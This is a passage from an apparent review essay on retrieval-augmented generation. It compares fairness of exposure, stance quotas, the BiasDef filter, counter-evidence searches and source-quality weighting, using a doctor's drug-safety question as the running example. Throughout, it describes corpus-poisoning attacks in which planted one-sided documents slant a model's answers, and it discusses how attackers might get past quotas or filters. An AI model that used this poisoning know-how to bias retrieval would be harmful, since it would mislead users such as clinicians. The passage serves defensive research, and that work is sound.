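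Those experiments test whether documents are treated fairly, while *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) tests whether people who search for different subjects get equally good answers. The study used Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history, grouped by popularity, the age of the topic, the age of the article and the first letter of the title. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, with and without ten retrieved documents. The score, out of 100, measured how closely the wording matched the original.

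Retrieval raised the average article-writing score but often widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. With Gemma and BM25, the gap between popularity groups in geography grew from 8.3 points to 20.8. With LLaMA, it grew from 5.7 points to 14.7–14.9, depending on the retriever.

The results were different for writing titles. In geography, retrieval narrowed the popularity gap from 24.8 points to between 9.6 and 13.9 with Gemma, and from 7.0 to between 2.0 and 3.0 with LLaMA. Yet the same task produced the study's most unequal gains, with one popularity group improving by 36.7 points more than another when Gemma used BM25. Both results can be true only if a group that had been far behind overtook the other. Unequal gains can therefore mean that retrieval is helping those who need it most.

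Some of the gaps may also be noise, because the geography set had only 144 queries, or about 36 per group. When Gemma wrote geography titles without retrieval, grouping them by first letter produced a gap of 20.7 points, although the first letter should have little to do with how hard a title is to write. The popularity gaps for articles are more convincing because they were larger than the corresponding alphabetical gaps, but they are still rough estimates.

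Dehghan and McDonald found that groups with more exposure sometimes had more accurate answers and sometimes less accurate ones. They suggest that a group the model knows little about can gain a lot from a few documents. Each category had only four groups, so these correlations are weak evidence in either direction. They also measured exposure without changing it, so their results don't show whether a fair ranking would have narrowed the gaps.

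*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures the disparity between groups on nine topics. It also counts how many topics improve, because the average disparity can fall while one topic gets worse. For example, if every topic starts with a disparity of 0.2, and eight fall to 0.1 while the ninth rises to 0.5, the average still falls to about 0.14.

### What one user receives

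Averaging over repeated requests creates a similar problem for individual users. In Kim and Diaz's definition, perfectly fair exposure puts each of the m useful documents in the top k for k/m of requests, where m is larger than k. With their four equally relevant running-shoe companies and two places, each company would appear in half of the answers. A shopper loses little, because any two of the companies would answer the question.

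The doctor's documents are not interchangeable in the same way. With 20 relevant documents and five places, equal exposure means each document appears in 25% of the answers. If 100 doctors ask the question and the system draws the five documents at random, about 40 of them will see no report of liver damage. A deployed system draws only one ranking per request, and a doctor cannot tell from the answer which reports the draw left out.

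Whether randomness is an improvement depends on the original ranking. If the three harm reports ranked just below the top five, about 60 of the 100 doctors would now see at least one of them. If the reports were already in the top five, about 40 doctors who would have seen them now see none. A doctor who asked three times would have about a 6% chance of missing all three reports every time, but she may see no reason to repeat a question that seemed to have a clear answer.

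Even a better schedule of turns can't give all 20 documents equal exposure and show every doctor a harm report when each answer has only five places. At 25% exposure each, the three harm reports fill an average of 0.75 places per answer, so at least a quarter of the answers must contain none of them. To put one in every answer, the system would have to show each harm report at least a third of the time on average and each reassuring report no more than about 24% of the time. With seven places, equal exposure would just allow a harm report in every answer, because the three reports would fill an average of 1.05 places.

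## Tests of stance quotas and stance filters

A stance quota reserves places for each side, so it can put a harm report in every answer, which taking turns can't do. Yang and colleagues built one to counter true but one-sided documents. Wu and Saxena instead designed BiasDef, a filter that removes documents whose combination of relevance and stance suggests that someone planted them.

### Two for, two against, one neutral

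Yang and colleagues' system sits between the retriever and the generator:

1. The retriever returns 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question.
2. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
3. If a group is short, the system looks for more documents of that kind between ranks 21 and 50.
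4. If it still has fewer than five documents, it fills the remaining places by rank, whatever their stance.
5. It adds an instruction telling the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

A stance quota doesn't require identifying which documents an attacker planted. A manufacturer could publish 20 reassuring articles and still get only two or three of the five places. But with enough articles, the manufacturer could push every harm report below rank 50, leaving none to fill the reserved places.

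Yang and colleagues trained the classifier, a version of the 355-million-parameter language model RoBERTa-large, on arguments from ProCon and neutral Wikipedia texts. They tested it only on topics absent from its training data. Its average F1 score, which counts both missed and wrongly applied labels, was 0.889 out of 1. It scored 0.973 on neutral documents but only 0.856 on supporting and 0.848 on opposing ones. Most of its errors therefore confused supporting and opposing documents, which is the most harmful kind of error for a quota.

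### The quota and the instruction

Yang and colleagues tested the quota alone and the instruction alone at the two largest doses of planted documents, using Claude Opus 4.8 to generate the answers. A stance score of 0 means the answers favoured neither side on average.

| Side planted | Poisoning share | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
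| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the change came from the quota, which by itself moved the score 0.19 to 0.29 closer to zero. The instruction alone moved it by 0.02 to 0.13. An instruction can't supply arguments that the retriever left out. It also requires a balanced answer to any contested question, which pushes the score towards zero whatever the documents contain. The last column is therefore weaker evidence about retrieval than the "quota only" column.

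At the smallest dose, two planted documents per topic, the combined method reduced the slant by about 0.11 in each direction, but the reduction was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.18).

The combined method also worked with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Llama-4-Maverick-17B and Gemma-4-31B. At the largest dose of supporting documents, it reduced their scores from a range of +0.318 to +0.495 to a range of +0.045 to +0.063. With opposing documents planted, all four scores ended within 0.05 of zero. Gemma improved least with opposing documents, but these had hardly moved its answers even without the method.

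Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor and nearly a second on an ordinary processor, while Claude took about six seconds to write the answer. Classifying all 50 takes almost four seconds on the ordinary processor.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the combined method made answers worse when nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4 rated pairs of answers on five-point scales without being told which system had produced each one. The combined method raised coverage of the relevant arguments from 4.00 to 4.51 and relevance from 4.72 to 4.88, while accuracy and support from the sources barely changed. Two people who rated 50 of the pairs also scored its coverage higher, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. Because this check tested only the combined method, some of the gain in coverage may come from the instruction to consider both sides.

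### When the classifier misreads a document

At the largest dose, 23% to 30% of questions had at least one misclassified document among the five that reached the generator. One question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two planted documents supported voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled them as opposed to digital voting because of their hostile tone. They took places reserved for the opposing side, so the generator received four supporting documents and one neutral one. The number of planted documents it received rose from three to four.

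An average can obscure errors like this. With opposing documents planted, the quota alone produced an average score of +0.038, which looks almost perfect. But the questions with a misclassified document averaged −0.143, still leaning the attacker's way, while the rest averaged +0.094, leaning slightly the other way. Of six such comparisons, only this one showed a statistically significant difference.

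Classification errors should do more damage when one side is rare. The classifier mislabelled the stance of about 10% of the planted documents. Suppose it has the same error rate on the doctor's 20 documents and always confuses the two sides when it errs. On average, it would correctly label 2.7 of the three harm reports and mistake 1.7 of the 17 reassuring ones for harm reports. Nearly 40% of the candidates for the harm side's places would then be reassuring. Yang and colleagues' test could not reveal this problem because their collection had almost equal numbers on each side. Their classifier was also trained on public debates, so it might well label a case report about "raised transaminases" neutral.

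### Equal space for unequal evidence

If the classifier gets every label right and all 20 documents are among the candidates, a quota always gives the doctor at least two harm reports.

With a stance quota, however, the retrieved documents no longer show how the evidence divides. A literature split 17 to three produces two documents on each side, and so does one split 1,000 to two. The doctor could not tell from the sources in her answer which split she was dealing with. In the HPV vaccine example, reports of persistent fatigue would take two of the five places, the same number as the large trials and monitoring studies.

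Journalists know this problem as false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible when clear evidence or consensus supports one of them. It attributes false balance to the habit of giving both sides in order to be fair, which suits opinions but not verifiable facts.

Yang and colleagues chose only contested questions, so their results don't show what a quota does to a settled one. On settled questions, a quota may even help an attacker. Two fringe articles at ranks 35 and 40 would never reach the generator in an ordinary system, but if they are the only opposing documents, the quota brings both into the top five. An attacker would only need to have the highest-ranked opposing document, and would no longer have to outrank the genuine documents. This follows from the quota rule, but nobody appears to have tested it.

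The generator might recognise a fringe claim and give it little weight. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models, including a Llama and a Mistral model, did not resort to false balance when the user was sceptical of science. The Llama model asserted the consensus more strongly, and its score on one measure rose from 0.066 to 0.185. However, that experiment varied the user's attitude, and a retrieved document may influence a model more. Amirshahi and colleagues found that one false document could override most of the health knowledge in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

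Readers may not catch the mistake either. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports giving RAG-like chatbots collections of fringe science, and argues that an outsider who didn't know where the material came from would have no reason to doubt the fluent answers.

An operator could switch the quota off for settled questions, but would need a way to identify them. If the system treats a question as settled whenever most documents agree, it will also switch the quota off for the doctor, since 17 of her 20 reports agree.

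### Missing evidence and third positions

A quota can only reorder what the search has found. In ten of Yang and colleagues' 420 cases, the system could not fill every group because the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50. For a question about selling birth control without a prescription, it selected three supporting documents and two opposing ones. This failure was fairly harmless, but if the dissenting group had been missing, all five places would have gone to majority and neutral documents, as they might have without a quota. Yang and colleagues' balanced collection made this unlikely, but a single failed replication in a large literature could easily rank below the top 50.

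Many questions also have more than two possible answers. The drug might damage the liver only in people who drink heavily, or only at high doses. A classifier with three labels would have to call such reports supporting or neutral, and both places for the harm side might go to reports about drinkers. Wu and Saxena argue that the main disagreement in most open debates is between two sides. That is plausible when the question is whether to adopt a policy, but less so when it is which of four treatments works best.

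*MULTI3IR* (2026) tested three retrievers that handle both text and images (MM-Embed-8B, GME-Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B), checking whether the top 20 documents included at least one for each perspective. With ordinary retrieval, the results concentrated heavily on one dominant perspective. Searching separately with a description of each perspective, and taking results from each search in turn, recovered documents that the original query had missed. This approach can handle more than two perspectives, but it searches only for those that someone has identified in advance.

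### How BiasDef chooses what to discard

BiasDef is based on the observation that planted passages have to rank highly and lean the same way. In Wu and Saxena's test, the retriever supplies 20 candidates, and BiasDef gives each one two coordinates. The x-coordinate is the passage's similarity to the query, and the y-coordinate is its polarization score, which estimates its stance from its embedding.

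BiasDef then tries many values of a relevance threshold, t. For each one, it compares the scores of the passages to the left of t, which are less relevant, with the scores of those to the right. It chooses the threshold at which the two sets of scores differ most:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\ \sum_y \hat q_L(y;t)\,\ln\frac{\hat q_L(y;t)}{\hat q_R(y;t)}$$

Here q̂_L and q̂_R are the estimated distributions of scores to the left and right of t. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. If the scores on the left are half positive and half negative, and 90% of those on the right are positive, the divergence is 0.51. If a lower threshold let more genuine passages into the right-hand group, and only 70% of its scores were then positive, the divergence would fall to 0.09. BiasDef would therefore keep the higher threshold.

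BiasDef discards everything to the right and passes the five most relevant remaining passages to the generator. The generator never receives the passages that best match the question, because BiasDef treats them as planted.

### What the theorems assume

Wu and Saxena prove three theorems about this rule. The first assumes that every planted passage is more relevant to the query than every genuine one. Under this assumption, the best threshold falls between the two groups, and BiasDef makes no errors. In their experiments, however, about 10% to 12% of the planted passages on WIKI-BALANCE and about 20% on the Reddit questions did not outrank the genuine ones.

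The second theorem covers the error from estimating the distributions with few passages. It assumes that one threshold is clearly best, that the passages are independent draws, and that the planted and genuine scores have different distributions. The error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of passages, so halving the error takes nearly six times as many passages. A system with 20 candidates would need about 113. The error is also smaller when the planted passages are more extreme.

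The third theorem covers cases where planted and genuine passages overlap in relevance. Some errors are then unavoidable, and the upper bound on their frequency rises with the overlap.

The mathematics also assumes that stance and relevance are unrelated among the genuine passages, which may not hold for minority evidence. If reports of harm use different words from the doctor's question, or match it unusually well, stance and relevance will be related even without an attack.

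### BiasDef's results

Wu and Saxena tested BiasDef with the same attack and questions they had used on MMR. Planted passages took 4% of the five places in the results when the attacker planted one per question, 19% with five and 20% with ten. More than 70% of queries returned no planted passages. If that figure covers all three attack sizes, planted passages took at least two of the five places, on average, in the remaining queries, which makes those failures fairly serious.

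The best earlier methods admitted about as few planted passages as BiasDef but lost more of the relevant pages. Under attack, BiasDef's recall was 0.48 to 0.60, compared with roughly 0.22 to 0.34 for MMR.

The answers improved more than the retrieved lists did. On average, BiasDef reduced the bias in answers to the WIKI-BALANCE questions 5.1-fold for Llama 3 8B, 6.3-fold for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 8.6-fold for GPT-4.1. The reduction was 4.9-fold on HotpotQA and 2.5-fold on the Reddit questions. With the DeepSeek model on WIKI-BALANCE, BiasDef removed about 84% of the bias, while MMR removed about 32%.

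These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because BiasDef filters passages by the same kind of score that Wu and Saxena used to measure bias in the answers. Yang and colleagues had a separate model judge the answers, so their evidence on stance is more independent. Nobody appears to have tested the quota and BiasDef on the same attack.

Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker can't easily get around the defence, because extreme, highly relevant passages are easy to detect and milder ones have less effect. To write passages that avoid detection and still have enough effect, the attacker would need to know the genuine passages, which the threat model rules out. That assumption is reasonable for a company's private files but much less so for Wikipedia, which anyone can read.

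Without an attack, BiasDef lowered recall from 0.64 to 0.56, so the system missed one in eight of the relevant pages it would otherwise have found. BiasDef uses the threshold where the scores differ most, which nearly always exists even in a clean collection, and has no separate step for deciding whether an attack has taken place. It also added an average of 465 milliseconds per query.

### Genuine dissent that looks planted

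Suppose the three harm reports are the only documents that discuss liver damage in detail. They match the doctor's question best and rank above the 17 reassuring reports. BiasDef filters out groups of highly relevant passages that take the same stance and differ from the rest, so it would discard all three and give the doctor five reassuring reports.

If the harm reports rank last instead, the scores again differ most at the boundary between the two groups, but the 17 reassuring reports are now on the right. BiasDef would discard them and pass on only the three harm reports. When all the reports on one side rank above all those on the other, BiasDef keeps the lower-ranked side, regardless of whether it is the minority or is correct.

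Real rankings are rarely this simple, and both outcomes are inferred from the rule. Wu and Saxena counted how many relevant pages BiasDef kept, but not which side the discarded pages supported. They could check this by comparing the stances of kept and discarded pages in a clean collection.

### Searching for counter-evidence

A system can also run a separate search for evidence against its first answer. A second query about liver injury from the drug could find harm reports that the first one missed, even if reassuring documents had filled the top five results. The second search won't always work, because a trial that found no liver injury also contains the words "liver injury". *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) addresses this problem with retrievers that take separate instructions to find supporting or attacking arguments.

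In *FVA-RAG*, Ravishankara (2025) had GPT-4o draft an answer, write queries designed to refute it, and search again. A second model estimated how strongly each new passage contradicted the draft. If any passage scored at least 0.5, GPT-4o rewrote the answer using both sets of passages. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, about 80% of the answers were correct. Two other self-correcting methods, Self-RAG and CRAG, got 71% to 74% right with the same model and number of searches.

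In one of the two collections, the new method corrected 124 of Self-RAG's errors but got 60 questions wrong that Self-RAG had answered correctly. A single contradicting passage is enough to trigger a rewrite, so either one correct harm report or one planted falsehood could change the answer. The questions also gave the method an advantage, since reliable sources usually contradict a popular myth.

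*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) made the second search more neutral. The system adds the draft answer to the question and searches for evidence that might support or contradict the draft. In one case, the draft named the wrong winner of an oceanography award, and the second search found a list with the right one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the Claude run, the extra step improved 180 answers and made eight worse.

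This safety record depends partly on a rule that the system accepts a changed answer only if it shares words with the evidence it cites. The benefit of searching with the draft answer is less clear, because a version that repeated the original question performed about as well on 300 HotpotQA questions.

*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) came closest to testing minority evidence. It used 48 invented cases in which several coordinated pages gave the same false answer and an official record gave the right one. The first search never returned the official record. The system then tried to identify which missing fact would settle the matter and could run up to two more searches for it, each returning three documents.

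With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system answered 45 of the 48 questions correctly. A version that made ordinary follow-up searches answered 38, so most of the benefit came from making any follow-up search. The entire difference was in two-step cases, where the first record named an archive or rule that the system then had to search for. The more directed searches took 60% longer.

RobustRAG and TrustRAG, two defences that rely on agreement, answered none of the questions correctly. This was nearly inevitable because they had only the first set of documents, a limit they share with quotas and filters. The test also favoured the searching systems. The true record was official and labelled as final, whereas a doctor's case report has no such label, and Zhao and colleagues did not try to make the planted pages outrank the record in later searches.

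### Weighting documents by quality

A system can favour better evidence instead of counting sides. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user posts. They used ten queries and 120 health documents, ten of them planted. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

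The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten queries. These documents were also correctly labelled as written by users or AI. Documents with false labels were harder to keep out, so the method protects a collection only as well as the operator can verify sources.

Under these weights, a patient's post would need about 2.4 times the similarity of a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it. A published case report would keep the full weight of 0.95, but systems that grade evidence by study design give it a much lower weight. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) gives a systematic review a weight of 0.95, a case report 0.35 and an expert's opinion 0.25. This ranking makes sense for questions about whether a treatment works, but not for questions about rare harms, so the weights would have to depend on the question.

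Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, combined study type, date and a model's judgement of rigour, and also removed studies that disagreed with the rest. For each study i, their system calculates how much the measured disagreement falls when it leaves that study out:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\tau^2-\tau^2_{(-i)}}{\tau^2}$$

τ² is the disagreement among all the studies, and τ²₍₋ᵢ₎ is the disagreement without study i. Suppose four studies reject the claim that the drug damages the liver and one supports it. Leaving out the dissenter makes the disagreement vanish, so its Δ is 1, the highest possible value. Leaving out any of the others makes the remaining studies more evenly divided, so their Δ is negative. The system drops the dissenter unless its reliability score is above a set level. A large trial would probably pass, but a case report starts with a low score for its study type. *Med-R²*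 (2025) has a similar rule and filters out the lower-rated of two conflicting documents.

The benefits are also smaller than the headline figure suggests. Sun and colleagues report a gain of up to 11.4 percentage points on medical exam questions, but this compares Llama 3 8B's accuracy with their method (44.0%) to its accuracy with evidence chosen without regard to quality (32.6%). With no evidence, the model scored 38.7%. Across the four small models they tested on MedQA, the best version of the method beat using no evidence by 2.4 to 5.3 points. Exam questions also have accepted answers, so a system would rarely lose marks for dropping minority evidence that was correct.

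Other systems estimate reliability without a fixed table. *ConflictRAG* (2026) looks for contradictions and scores each source's credibility, and reports that its scoring outperformed hand-made rules by 7.1%. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) can use a document's search rank as a measure of reliability, and proves that its method resists planted documents under certain assumptions. But if popularity affects the rank, the defence will also favour popular documents.

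### Showing readers how the sources divide

A system could also tell the doctor that 17 of the 20 reports it found describe no liver damage and three describe some. That would show both the dissent and its size, whereas a quota hides the size. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) argues for showing users when sources disagree, because an explanation of why an answer is uncertain may be more useful than a single fluent answer.

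Readers seem to look at evidence when they get it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, participants reported using the evidence more often (67.8% overall) than any other information, including the AI's verdict and stated certainty. They often complained that the documents did not name their sources. Some found evidence more credible simply because it contained statistics, so readers might trust a tally of 17 to three more than they should.

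The study did not test such a tally, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether one helps readers judge minority evidence. The classifier's errors would also distort the count. If one label in ten were wrong, the tally would show four or five harm reports on average instead of three.

A tally is also easy to inflate. After the manufacturer published its seven articles, the count would be 24 to three. If all seven described one trial, counting trials instead of documents would remove most of the inflation, but the system would first have to work out which documents describe the same trial.
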